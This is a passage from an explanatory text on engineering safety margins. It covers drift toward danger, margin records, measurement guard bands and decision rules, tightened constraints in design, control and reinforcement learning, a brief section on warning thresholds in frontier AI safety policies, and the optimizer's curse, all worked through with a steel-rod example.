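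Some of Rasmussen's evidence does not depend on accidents. Studies of nuclear power plants repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often for sensible reasons such as a heavy workload. This supports the claim that people adapt rules to save effort, though it does not show that they usually move towards danger. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift towards danger. The simulation shows that his explanation is consistent, but measuring how common or how fast drift is would require data from real companies.

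Drift is not inevitable, either. Rasmussen acknowledges that industry had reached a high level of safety, and that safety campaigns can counter cost pressure while they last. He is more doubtful about adding margin, because people are very likely to adapt and use it up. The effect depends on how much of the added margin they use. Suppose a company replaces a 5 cm² rod with a 6 cm² one, which adds 25 kN of strength.

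| Rod | Average load (kN) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm² | 100 | 3.9% |
| 6 cm², same load | 100 | 0.07% |
| 6 cm², users add 10 kN | 110 | 0.5% |
| 6 cm², users add 25 kN | 125 | 5.5% |

If users consume 10 kN of the added margin, the thicker rod is still much safer than the old one. If they consume all 25 kN, it is slightly more dangerous than the old one, because the strength of a thicker rod varies more.

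Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He suggests this may be safer than a large margin that wears away unpredictably. This approach would suit a crane with a load gauge and an alarm, where the operator can see the limit and put the load down. It is less suitable when the failure limit is uncertain or when failure is sudden, as with a rod that snaps without warning.

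### Overdesign and margin records

Engineers also complain about the opposite problem, that hidden margins make products too heavy and expensive. A heavier truck uses more fuel throughout its life. But Eckert and colleagues note that removing every surplus can make the next generation more expensive to develop, because existing parts can no longer absorb new requirements. Whether a surplus is wasteful depends on its purpose, which often nobody has written down.

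A record of each margin's owner and purpose helps with both problems. For a rod with an expected load of 100 kN, it might look like this:

| Purpose | Size (kN) | Owner | When it can be released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading by users | 20 | Requirements engineer | Only if expected use changes |
| Late increases in the load | 10 | Designer | When the client fixes the load |
| Errors in the strength model | 15 | Structural analyst | When tests confirm the model |

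The rod needs 145 kN of strength, which requires a steel cross-section of 5.8 cm². If the designer proposes another 20 kN for overloading, the record shows that the requirements engineer has already allowed for it. If the client raises the load by 20 kN, the designer has only 10 kN set aside and must add steel or openly ask another owner to give up some margin. Once tests confirm the strength model, the analyst can release 15 kN of margin and save about 0.5 kg of steel per metre. The designer can also use the record to see which margins to include in the cutoff before running an optimizer.

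*An assumption network-based approach to support margin allocation and management* links margins to the assumptions behind them, using an early aircraft design as its example. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, engineers can trace which other assumptions depend on it and which margins are meant to cover the error.

Keeping such records takes work, and some engineers have reasons not to. Volvo's designers sometimes kept quiet about their margins so that they could respond to later demands. Suppliers may do the same, hoping to sell a slightly altered part for the next generation. A designer who records 10 kN for late changes may also reasonably fear that a production engineer will cut it. The record therefore works only if the margin's owner has the authority to refuse the cut.

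There is little direct evidence of how well records work. Volvo's engineers began to use the term "design margin" more widely after the study began, but Eckert and colleagues did not measure whether trucks became lighter or failed less often. They cite Dawson, Fixson and Whitney, who found that projects reached a workable design much more successfully when everyone involved had an incentive to manage safety factors. As a modest first step, Eckert and colleagues suggest that designers flag parts with critically small margins in the design software, where colleagues will see the warning before changing anything.

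## Guard bands against measurement error

An inspector has only a measurement to go by when judging whether a finished rod is strong enough, and that measurement may be wrong. Laboratories allow for this by accepting only readings that clear the limit by a set amount, called a guard band.

### Limits on the true value and on the reading

The usual definitions come from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which measurement scientists know as JCGM 106. It is a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for measurements used in law and trade.

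- **A tolerance limit** applies to the true value of the item. It is the cutoff that the item really has to meet.
- **An acceptance limit** applies to the measured value.
- **The guard band** is the interval between the two.

Suppose a rod must have a true strength of at least 100 kN, and the inspector accepts only readings of 104 kN or more. The tolerance limit is 100, the acceptance limit is 104 and the guard band is 4 kN wide. An inspection can end in four ways:

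| | Reading of 104 kN or more | Reading below 104 kN |
|---|---|---|
| True strength of 100 kN or more | Valid acceptance | False rejection |
| True strength below 100 kN | False acceptance | Valid rejection |

Accepting a rod with a true strength of 98 kN because it reads 105 kN is a false acceptance. Rejecting a rod with a true strength of 102 kN is a false rejection, even if the instrument reads exactly 102 kN and the rod is rejected only because that reading falls within the guard band. Without a guard band, the acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit, a rule known as simple acceptance.

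### The rule for a single item

The standard uncertainty of a measurement, u, is the standard deviation of the values that the true strength could plausibly have, given the reading. Suppose the inspector estimates a rod's strength from its diameter and hardness, with a standard uncertainty of 2 kN. If the errors follow a normal curve and the inspector knows nothing else about the rod, its true strength follows a normal curve centred on the reading, y. The chance that it falls below the tolerance limit T is then

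Φ(−(y − T)/u).

This chance shrinks as the reading rises. To keep it at or below some level p, the inspector finds the number k for which Φ(−k) = p and requires the reading to be at least k standard uncertainties above the limit:

accept only if y ≥ T + ku.

The guard band is therefore ku wide. The table shows the acceptance limits for the rod and for an example from OIML, a metal drinks container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals (kPa). The standard uncertainty for the container is 8.6 kPa.

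| k | Chance of false acceptance for a reading exactly at the acceptance limit | Acceptance limit, rod (kN) | Acceptance limit, container (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 490 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 103.3 | 504.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 104 | 507.2 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 104.7 | 510.0 |

In OIML's example, the container bursts at a measured pressure of 509.7 kPa. It passes with k = 2 but narrowly fails with k = 2.33. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the British body that accredits laboratories, gives a second reading of 495.2 kPa. That reading is above the tolerance limit, and the container has a 73% chance of meeting the limit. A laboratory that requires 95% confidence must still reject the container, even though the rejection is probably a mistake.

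The percentages in the table are the worst case for an accepted item. A rod measured at 106 kN is three standard uncertainties above the limit and has about a 0.1% chance of being too weak.

Guard bands also depend on the instrument having no hidden bias. OIML assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows of. If the instrument reads 4 kN too high and nobody notices, a rod that reads 104 kN has a 50% chance of being too weak, because the bias cancels out the guard band.

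Other information about the rod can also change the chance of false acceptance. Suppose the rod comes from a batch with an average strength of 90 kN and a standard deviation of 7.2 kN. A reading of 104 kN is then more likely to be an overestimate, because few rods in the batch are that strong. If the inspector averages the reading with the batch average, weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation, the best estimate drops to 103 kN and the chance of false acceptance rises from 2.3% to 6%.

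### The average over many items

A customer who buys thousands of items may care more about how many faulty ones get through than about the risk for any particular one. OIML defines the specific consumer's risk as the chance that a particular accepted item is faulty. The global consumer's risk is the chance that an item picked at random from production is both faulty and accepted. This average risk depends on the factory as well as the instrument, because inspectors make fewer wrong decisions when few items are near the limit.

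OIML gives the example of electrical resistors that must each have a resistance within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. The machine that makes them produces an average resistance of 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12, so about 10% of its output is out of tolerance. The manufacturer tests every resistor with a fast meter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms. It sets a guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side and accepts only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500.

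Of every 100 resistors, about 90 are good and 10 are faulty. The inspection accepts 83 good resistors and 1 faulty one, and rejects 7 good resistors and 9 faulty ones. The share of faulty resistors among those the customer receives falls from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors were good.

Much of this improvement comes from the inspection itself. With the same meter and no guard band, the manufacturer would ship about 19 faulty resistors for every 1,000 made and reject 37 good ones. Adding the guard band reduces the faulty resistors shipped to 10 but raises the good ones rejected to 69. Because it scraps 32 more good resistors to stop 9 more faulty ones, it saves money only if shipping a faulty resistor costs more than about three and a half times as much as scrapping a good one.

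A strict target can require rejecting more good items for each faulty one caught. In another of OIML's examples, 42 of every 1,000 ball bearings wobble by more than the permitted 2 micrometres. To ship no more than 1 faulty bearing per 1,000 made, the manufacturer must lower the acceptance limit to about 1.7 micrometres, which means rejecting about 75 good bearings per 1,000 made.

Moving the acceptance limit to reduce false acceptances always increases false rejections, and vice versa. A better instrument can reduce both. In an OIML example with no guard band, a fivefold reduction in measurement uncertainty lowers false acceptances from about 0.1% to 0.04% of all items, and false rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%.

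The average risk is usually well below the risk for an item at the acceptance limit, because most items are further inside the limit. A maker who minimizes weight removes this advantage. If the maker trims every rod until its reading is exactly at the acceptance limit, about half of the rods are too weak with no guard band, and about 2.3% are too weak with an acceptance limit of 104 kN. The rule for a single item still gives the right figure, but an average from an earlier batch of untrimmed rods would greatly understate the risk.

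### The test uncertainty ratio

Calibration laboratories, which check measuring instruments, often set guard bands using the test uncertainty ratio, or TUR. Delker (2021), in *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, defines it as the tolerance divided by the measurement uncertainty at 95% confidence:

TUR = L/U,

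where L is the distance from the target value to either tolerance limit, and U is twice the standard uncertainty. For the resistors, L is 0.2 ohms and U is 0.08, so the ratio is 2.5. A high ratio means that the instrument is precise compared with the tolerance. OIML warns that people sometimes define such ratios vaguely or incompletely, so a laboratory that quotes "4 to 1" should say what it divided by what.

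Two formulas turn the ratio into an acceptance limit, A, measured from the target value. The first is the root-sum-square formula:

A = L × √(1 − 1/TUR²).

This is the same as A² + U² = L², which is where the name comes from. For the resistors, A is √(0.2² − 0.08²), or 0.183 ohms.

The second comes from Keysight Technologies' *A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk*. Quality Magazine identifies it as "Method 6" in the handbook for Z540.3, a US calibration standard that limits average false acceptances to 2%. The formula subtracts a fraction M of the uncertainty from the tolerance:

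A = L − M × U, where M = 1.04 − e^(0.38 ln(TUR) − 0.54).

With a ratio of 2.5, M is about 0.21 and A is again 0.183 ohms.

Michael Dobbert developed the method at Keysight for laboratories that do not know how many of the instruments they receive are already faulty. The risk of false acceptance is highest somewhere between two extremes: if all the instruments are good, there are no faulty ones to accept, and if nearly all are far outside the tolerance, few are close enough to pass by mistake. Dobbert calculated this worst case for a range of ratios, found the guard band that would reduce it to 2%, and fitted a curve to the results. For a ratio of 2.5 with no guard band, the worst-case false-acceptance rate is 3.5%, which occurs when about 63% of the instruments are good.

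The table compares these formulas on the resistors, for the machine and meter described above. The last row uses the rule for a single item with k = 2, which subtracts the full uncertainty.

| Rule | Accept readings within (ohms) | Faulty resistors accepted per 1,000 made | Good resistors rejected per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 0.200 | 19 | 37 |
| Root-sum-square | 0.183 | 11 | 63 |
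| Method 6 | 0.183 | 11 | 64 |
| OIML's choice | 0.180 | 10 | 69 |
| Full uncertainty | 0.120 | 0.5 | 248 |

The first row already meets the 2% target because 90% of this machine's resistors are good, so the worst case does not arise. Method 6 rejects more resistors so that it can be used without knowing this. The guard band in the last row rejects good resistors amounting to about a quarter of all production, in addition to the faulty ones, to stop the last 10 or so faulty resistors per 1,000. That could be reasonable for a pacemaker part but would be hard to justify for a toaster part.

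Delker also found that the first two formulas give similar results, and recommends either. In Method 6, the fraction M becomes negative at ratios above about 4.6, which puts the acceptance limit outside the tolerance, and Delker advises against using the formula above 4. Both formulas are designed to limit average risk, so an individual resistor that reads 0.183 ohms from the target still has about a one in three chance of being faulty if nothing else is known about it. They also assume that items are centred between the limits. Delker and Peguero report in *A guardbanding method for managing false accept risk under process bias* that the usual guidance misses the 2% target when items shift towards one limit.

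Neither formula suits the steel rod, which has a minimum strength but no maximum and therefore no tolerance to divide by the uncertainty. Delker says that if nothing is known about the items, the only option in this case is to subtract the full uncertainty from the limit. For a minimum strength, the uncertainty is added instead, which gives the rod an acceptance limit of 104 kN.

### Who pays for each error

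A false acceptance usually harms the user, and a false rejection usually harms the producer, so OIML calls their probabilities consumer's risk and producer's risk. These errors can also harm other people. If a falsely accepted rod breaks, it may injure a passer-by who had no say in the guard band.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, when a mistaken rejection is the more serious error. In another of OIML's examples, police measure car speeds with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded the 100 km/h limit before issuing a ticket. They should therefore issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This lets some speeding drivers go, but very few drivers are ticketed wrongly.

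Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because the producer and user share the consequences of wrong decisions. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, consider this name misleading. The risks are equal only for a reading exactly at the limit, and only if there is a single limit or the uncertainty is small compared with the tolerance. Even when the probabilities are equal, the costs may differ, since a broken rod may cost far more than a scrapped one.

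A more precise instrument does not necessarily benefit the buyer. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a 2 kg laboratory weight that may be wrong by at most 3 milligrams. If the measurement uncertainty is 1 milligram, the rules require a guard band of the same size, so the measured error must be within 2 milligrams. If the laboratory reduces the uncertainty to 0.3 milligrams, it can accept measured errors of up to 2.7 milligrams. If accepted weights are spread evenly over the permitted range and the buyer treats each one as exactly 2 kg, the standard uncertainty of the buyer's weight grows from about 1.3 to 1.6 milligrams. The producer has used the better measurement to reject fewer weights, and the average gap between the accepted weights' errors and the 3-milligram limit has shrunk.

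The buyer and seller should agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because their interests conflict. UKAS compares two rules for a surface whose roughness must be between 1.5 and 1.9, measured with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. A reading of 1.85 passes under simple acceptance but fails with a guard band of two standard uncertainties. If they saw this reading first, the seller would argue for simple acceptance and the buyer for the guard band. Choosing the rule to suit the result would also make the stated risk much less meaningful.

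ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that reports a pass or fail to use a documented decision rule that takes uncertainty into account, but it does not prescribe a particular rule. According to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, the standard recognizes that no single rule can suit every kind of test. Accreditation bodies are still developing their advice on how to choose one. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a plan to publish a revised guide by the end of 2026.

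Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore measurement uncertainty, saying they accept the risk. UKAS objects that nobody can accept a risk of unknown size. Suppose an item's error must be between -1 and 1, and the reading is 0.5. A rule that ignores uncertainty passes the item. With a standard uncertainty of 0.1, the item is almost certain to be within the limits, but the chance is 37% with an uncertainty of 2 and only 8% with an uncertainty of 10.

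The laboratory and customer can usually solve this with a short conversation beforehand. In UKAS's example, a customer wants to know whether a thread can hold 10 newtons, about the weight of a kilogram. The laboratory can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons at 95% confidence, so it proposes to apply a measured load of 10.1 newtons. If the thread holds, there is about a 2.3% chance that the true load was below 10 newtons. Simple acceptance can also be a valid rule if the parties first agree on a maximum uncertainty. That maximum limits how far a wrongly accepted item is likely to miss the requirement, but an item that reads exactly at the limit still has a 50% chance of not meeting it.

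### Errors outside the guard band

A guard band covers only the difference between the reading and the true value at the time of measurement, so it does not correct a tolerance limit set in the wrong place. Suppose a rod reads exactly 104 kN and the inspector uses k = 2. The rod's true strength is 97.7% likely to be at least 100 kN. But the load averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 10 kN, so the rod still has a 35% chance of failing. A factor of safety is needed to cover heavier loads. OIML treats tolerance limits as fixed and leaves the choice to business or policy.

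A guard band also does not protect against a hazard that nobody measured. The inspector's reading gives the rod's strength under a straight pull. If the installer hangs the load 1 mm off centre, the rod begins to yield at about 77 kN, and a cracked fitting at its end could fail at any load. OIML notes that risks missing from the analysis are unrelated to measurement uncertainty, so a more precise strength test would not reveal either problem.

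The reading also goes out of date. A rod with a true strength of 104 kN falls below 100 kN once rust has removed 4% of its steel, even though the inspector's certificate was correct on the day of the test. A wider guard band would delay that fall only if the rod had been made thicker to pass.

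## Tightened constraints in design, control and machine learning

A guard band allows for errors in measuring a finished rod. A designer has to allow for errors earlier, while the rod is only a calculation. One way is to give the optimizer a stricter cutoff than the real one, which engineers call a tightened constraint. The optimizer then stops exactly at the stricter cutoff, which leaves a gap between the design and the real cutoff.

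### From a failure chance to a margin

Suppose the designer will accept a chance p of missing the real cutoff, c. Write ŝ(x) for the predicted safety score of option x. The true score differs from the prediction by an error that follows a normal curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The requirement is

P(true score ≥ c) ≥ 1 − p.

The true score falls below c only if the error lowers it by more than ŝ(x) − c, which is (ŝ(x) − c)/σ standard deviations. The chance of meeting the cutoff is therefore Φ((ŝ(x) − c)/σ). Let k be the number for which Φ(k) = 1 − p. Because Φ always rises, the chance is at least 1 − p exactly when (ŝ(x) − c)/σ is at least k, or

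ŝ(x) ≥ c + kσ.

The requirement is now an ordinary cutoff, kσ above the original one. It has the same form as the guard-band rule, except that σ covers all sources of difference between the prediction and the outcome, not just measurement error. For a failure chance of one in a thousand, k is 3.09.

For the rod, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between strength and load, √(4A² + 100). The tightened constraint is

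25A ≥ 100 + 3.09 × √(4A² + 100).

Subtracting 100 from both sides and squaring gives a quadratic equation for the rod that just meets the constraint:

586.8A² − 5,000A + 9,045 = 0.

Its solutions are 2.61 and 5.915. Squaring introduced the smaller one, which gives a rod that fails 99.9% of the time. The designer uses the larger one, rounded up to 5.92 cm².

This rod has an average strength of 148 kN, which just meets the new cutoff, as the 4 cm² rod just met the old one. The new cutoff is 48 kN higher, so the rod's strength now exceeds the load by 48 kN on average.

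At the multiplier of 0.04 cm² per kilonewton, the 48 kN gap requires an extra 1.92 cm² of steel, or 1.5 kg per metre, which makes the rod 48% heavier. The table shows how much steel other targets add.

| Accepted chance of failure | k | Cross-section A (cm²) | Weight per metre (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.14 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 5.37 | 4.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
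| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.43 | 5.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 6.92 | 5.43 |

Below a risk of 1 in 100, each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.4 kg per metre. The small increases in the last rows rely on the normal curve far from the average, where Freudenthal and Payne's strength tests departed from it.

A designer who distrusts such probabilities can instead require the constraint to hold for every value in a chosen range. *Robust Design Optimization via Failure Domain Bounding*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, develops this worst-case approach. Suppose the load can be as high as 120 kN and the steel's strength as low as 21 kN per square centimetre, each two standard deviations from its average. The rod then needs a cross-section of 120/21, or 5.72 cm² rounded up.

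Crespo and colleagues also measure a design's robustness by how far a range around the expected values can widen before it includes a failure. For a rod on the original cutoff, this distance is zero. For the 5.92 cm² rod, the range can extend 2.2 standard deviations in both load and strength, to a load of 122 kN and a strength of 20.6 kN per square centimetre. This distance is less than the 3.09 standard deviations in the probability calculation, which accounts for how seldom heavy loads and weak steel occur together.

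### When the data are few

So far the designer has known the steel's average strength and standard deviation exactly. Real designers estimate both from test samples, so the tightened cutoff may be in the wrong place. With 10 samples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%. If it is 24% too low, the calculation gives a rod of 5.63 cm², whose true chance of failure is about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000.

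Del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino show in *Cutting the Double Loop* that designers who treated their estimates as exact used the right amount of material on average, but an unacceptable share of their designs were less reliable than intended. Like the 4 cm² rod, a design that exactly meets an estimated limit violates the true limit about half the time.

To allow for this, the designer calculates a conservative A-basis strength by subtracting k estimated standard deviations from the estimated average. The multiplier k rises from 2.33 with perfect knowledge to 3.98 with 10 samples.

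Because an A-basis value does not control the rod's failure chance, the three authors propose a "precision margin", which depends on the design's reliability and shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Their simplest version sets aside part of the estimated strength per unit of area:

z × τ/√m,

where τ is the standard deviation of the material's strength, m is the number of samples, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Four times as many samples halve this margin. The table applies both methods to the steel rod, assuming that the estimates happen to come out at 25 and 2 kN per square centimetre.

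| Steel samples | k for the A-basis strength | A-basis strength (kN/cm²) | Cross-section with precision margin, for a 1 in 1,000 target (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.98 | 17.0 | 6.24 |
| 50 | 2.86 | 19.3 | 6.06 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 19.6 | 6.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 20.3 | 5.92 |

This version accounts only for errors in the average, and too many of its designs still missed strict targets. A more demanding version raises the required reliability enough that the true reliability meets the original target with a chosen level of confidence.

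The paper tests the methods on a beam fixed at one end, with a target failure chance of 0.135% for each of two constraints, and repeats the design 40 times with new material data. With 100 material tests, the average cross-section was 9.53 square inches when the estimates were treated as exact, 9.93 with the more demanding margin and 10.17 with A-basis values. With 1,000 tests, the figures were 9.51, 9.58 and 10.05. The extra material needed because of limited data therefore fell from about 4% to less than 1% with the more demanding margin, while the A-basis designs stayed more than 5% heavier than necessary. The precision margin covers only the error from limited sampling, so according to the paper it could never replace a factor of safety.

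### Margins that change with conditions

The three-second rule requires half the following distance at half the speed. A fixed distance would have to be long enough for the fastest driver, which is longer than everyone else needs. Other margins can vary with conditions if someone knows how the error changes with them.

Lyu and Liu (2026), in *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, derive such a margin for self-driving cars. Many route planners use a simple model in which a car goes exactly where its wheels point. On a fast bend, a real car's tyres slip and the car drifts outward, perhaps out of its lane. The size of the drift follows from four steps:

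1. A bend with curvature κ (one divided by its radius) requires a sideways acceleration of v²κ at speed v. The planner assumes that the car has this acceleration immediately.
2. To follow the bend, the planner turns the front wheels by an angle of about Lκ, where L is the distance between the axles. At first only the front tyres push the car sideways. Their force is CLκ, where C is the stiffness of the tyres, so a car of mass M accelerates at CLκ/M.
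3. Write v_c² for CL/M. The acceleration falls short by (v² − v_c²)κ.
4. If this shortfall lasts for T seconds, the car drifts outward by ½(v² − v_c²)κT².

For the simulated car, v_c is 12 metres a second. Lyu and Liu simplify the result to a margin of

a × v²κ, where a = ½(1 − v_c²/v_max²)T²,

and v_max is the highest speed allowed. With a top speed of 18 metres a second and a plan 1.5 seconds long, a is 0.625. At 15 metres a second on a bend with a radius of 67 metres, the margin is 2.1 metres. The simulated car drifted 1.04 metres.

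The derivation is only approximate. At 12 metres a second, the formula in step 4 gives no drift, but the simulated car drifted 0.42 metres, so the formula is not the upper limit Lyu and Liu treat it as. The final margin still exceeded the drift at every speed in that test, because using v_max makes the margin much larger at low speeds. Lyu and Liu warn that the margin can be too small when the tyres are close to sliding, and that slow steering needs a separate allowance.

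They compared margins on 20 combinations of speed and curvature. Without a margin, the car drifted too far every time. A fixed margin of 1.94 metres was always enough but exceeded the drift by an average of 119 cm. A varying margin with a = 0.404 was also always enough, and it cut the average excess to 19 cm, a reduction of 84%. Its success in every case is expected, because they chose 0.404 to cover the worst of these same 20 cases. The formula's value of 0.625, which needs no simulations, would give an average excess of about 70 cm, a reduction of about 40%.

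In another test, the car replanned its route every 50 milliseconds. The varying margin averaged 3.8 cm and the fixed one 5.8 cm, but the car also stayed in its lane with no margin. The controller in this test planned with the accurate model of the car, so a margin had little error to cover.

A margin proportional to v²κ also gives a planner that can choose its speed an incentive to reduce the danger itself, because slowing down before a bend widens the usable part of the lane. With a fixed margin, slowing down leaves the usable width unchanged.

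In reinforcement learning, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens a risk threshold when conditions are about to change faster than the program can adapt. The program estimates the current conditions from recent experience and forecasts how far they will shift. It divides this shift by a recovery capacity, which Tomashevskiy sets from earlier shifts after which the program returned to safe behaviour. If the ratio, ρ, is above 1, the highest acceptable risk becomes

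normal threshold − b × (ρ − 1),

where b controls how strongly the threshold tightens. With a normal threshold of 0.30 and b = 0.1, for example, a forecast shift 50% beyond the recovery capacity lowers the threshold to 0.25.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car learning to merge into traffic. The traffic switched at random between patterns that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. In one version, a "shield" replaced any action whose forecast risk was above the threshold with a less risky one. Another version used the same forecast to penalize risky actions during learning, and a third did both. The table shows how often the car was in an unsafe situation, averaged over 10 runs.

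| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

All three versions were safer than the unprotected car, but the experiment does not show that varying the threshold was the reason, because it had no version with a shield and a constant threshold. The traffic also had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after any switch contained about 500 more switches. The first column is therefore a poor measure of how the car copes just after a change. Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the car still did its job, so the effect of the tightening on performance is unknown.

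### When the margin is too large

Each increase in the margin removes options, and eventually none may be left. If the rod has to fit a bracket that takes a cross-section of at most 6.5 cm², a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 is achievable but 1 in 100,000 is not.

Some safety margins cannot be met with any amount of steel. Suppose the designer does not assume a normal curve and wants a margin that works for any distribution with the same average and standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality then gives k = √(1/p − 1), which is 31.6 for a failure chance p of 1 in 1,000. Each extra square centimetre adds 25 kN of average strength but also up to 2 kN of standard deviation, which the margin multiplies by 31.6. The required strength therefore rises faster than the average strength, and no rod passes. The same happens for any k of 12.5 or more. The designer has to find more consistent steel, learn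 more about the distribution or accept a higher risk.

Too little data can have the same effect. In *Cutting the Double Loop*, adding the margin for fewer than 50 samples to a target of 1 failure in 10 million sometimes raised the required reliability above 100%. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the designer learns that the data cannot support the target.

A safety filter is a program that checks a controller's commands and changes them as little as possible to keep a system safe. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, calculate the largest workable margin for such a filter. For each state of the system, such as a spacecraft's position and speed, they find the command with the most safety to spare and record how much it has. The smallest of these amounts is the largest margin that leaves a permitted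 command in every state. With a larger margin, the system could reach a state in which the filter has to reject every command.

The margin also has a lower limit, because the filter takes time to compute. In their spacecraft example, a command takes effect 0.05 seconds after the computer starts work on it, and its safety score can fall by up to about 0.134 a second. The command must still be safe when it takes effect, and must then have enough safety left to last through the next computation. With a small reserve of 0.001, the margin must exceed

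(0.134 + 0.134) × 0.05 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0144.

The upper limit is about 0.0163, and Ogri and colleagues chose 0.0153. If the delay grew from 50 to about 57 milliseconds, the two limits would meet and no margin would satisfy both. The lower limit comes from a worst-case proof, so a smaller margin might work in practice. In their simulation, the filters with the margin never broke their safety condition. A filter with no margin broke it briefly, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe region.

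An optimizer can also fail to find a permitted option that exists. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planned the movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a heavy object around an obstacle. A neural network estimated whether the arm could stay safe indefinitely from any state, and each plan had to end in a state the network rated safe. The arm hit the obstacle in 83 of 500 runs. In 72 of those runs, the planner failed to satisfy the safety constraint before the collision, even though the arm was still in a state the network rated safe.

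Wang and colleagues caution that requiring a higher safety rating "could be counterproductive", because in their experience a tighter constraint makes the search harder and can make the solver unstable. They did not measure how collisions changed with the size of the margin, so they give no figure for how large a margin is too large.

### Warning levels for AI models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. One of these policies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Because the company tests models only at intervals, it also sets lower "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might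 reach a critical level before the next assessment. The first version of the framework, from 2024, already committed the company to keeping "an adequate safety buffer" for this reason.

The passages on the buffer give neither its size nor a way to calculate it, so an outsider cannot judge whether it is adequate. The formula for a tightened constraint suggests what the company would need to justify its buffer. Suppose scores on a dangerous-capability test rise by an average of 10 points between assessments, with a standard deviation of 3, and the test itself has a standard error of 2. To be 99% sure of raising the alarm in time, the company would need a buffer of 10 + 2.33 × √(3² + 2²), or about 18 points. It would also need to know which score corresponds to the critical level, and that may be the hardest part.

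An alert threshold is also weaker than a tightened constraint. Reaching it triggers an analysis and a response plan, but does not automatically block the model's release. If Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the threshold. That can be reasonable, just as an engineer can relax a margin once tests confirm an engineering model. However, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether to shrink the buffer. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

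In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical ones. They address less severe risks that may appear at lower capability, so they are not a buffer.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter written requirements. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify a safety margin that allows for the limitations of their evaluations and safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard just before a release. But developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so they may still calculate a margin carefully and apply it to a lenient cutoff.

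## Margins that cover typical options but not the chosen one

Engineers usually size a safety margin to cover the error they expect in a typical option's safety score, but an optimizer comparing many options tends to pick one whose score is too high. That option appears to be permitted, and it performs better than options that really are as safe as its score indicates.

Suppose ten suppliers sell steel with the same average strength, 25 kN/cm². The designer doesn't know this and tests ten samples from each. Samples have a standard deviation of 2 kN/cm², so each supplier's estimated average has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of 0.63 kN/cm². The lightest rod that appears to hold 100 kN uses the steel with the highest estimate, which is typically about 26 kN/cm². That rod has a cross-section of 3.85 cm² and a true average strength of only 96 kN.

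With one supplier, the rod is too weak half the time. With ten suppliers, the rod reaches 100 kN only if all ten estimates are too low, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

A margin based on typical errors does not fully correct this. A rod of this steel needs a cross-section of 5.92 cm² to have a failure chance of 1 in 1,000. A designer who tightens the constraint to reach that chance, but uses the highest of the ten estimates, calculates only 5.65 cm², and the rod fails about 1 time in 300.

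### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, the estimate for that option is too high on average, even if every estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, but its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

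The effect grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with 1,000.

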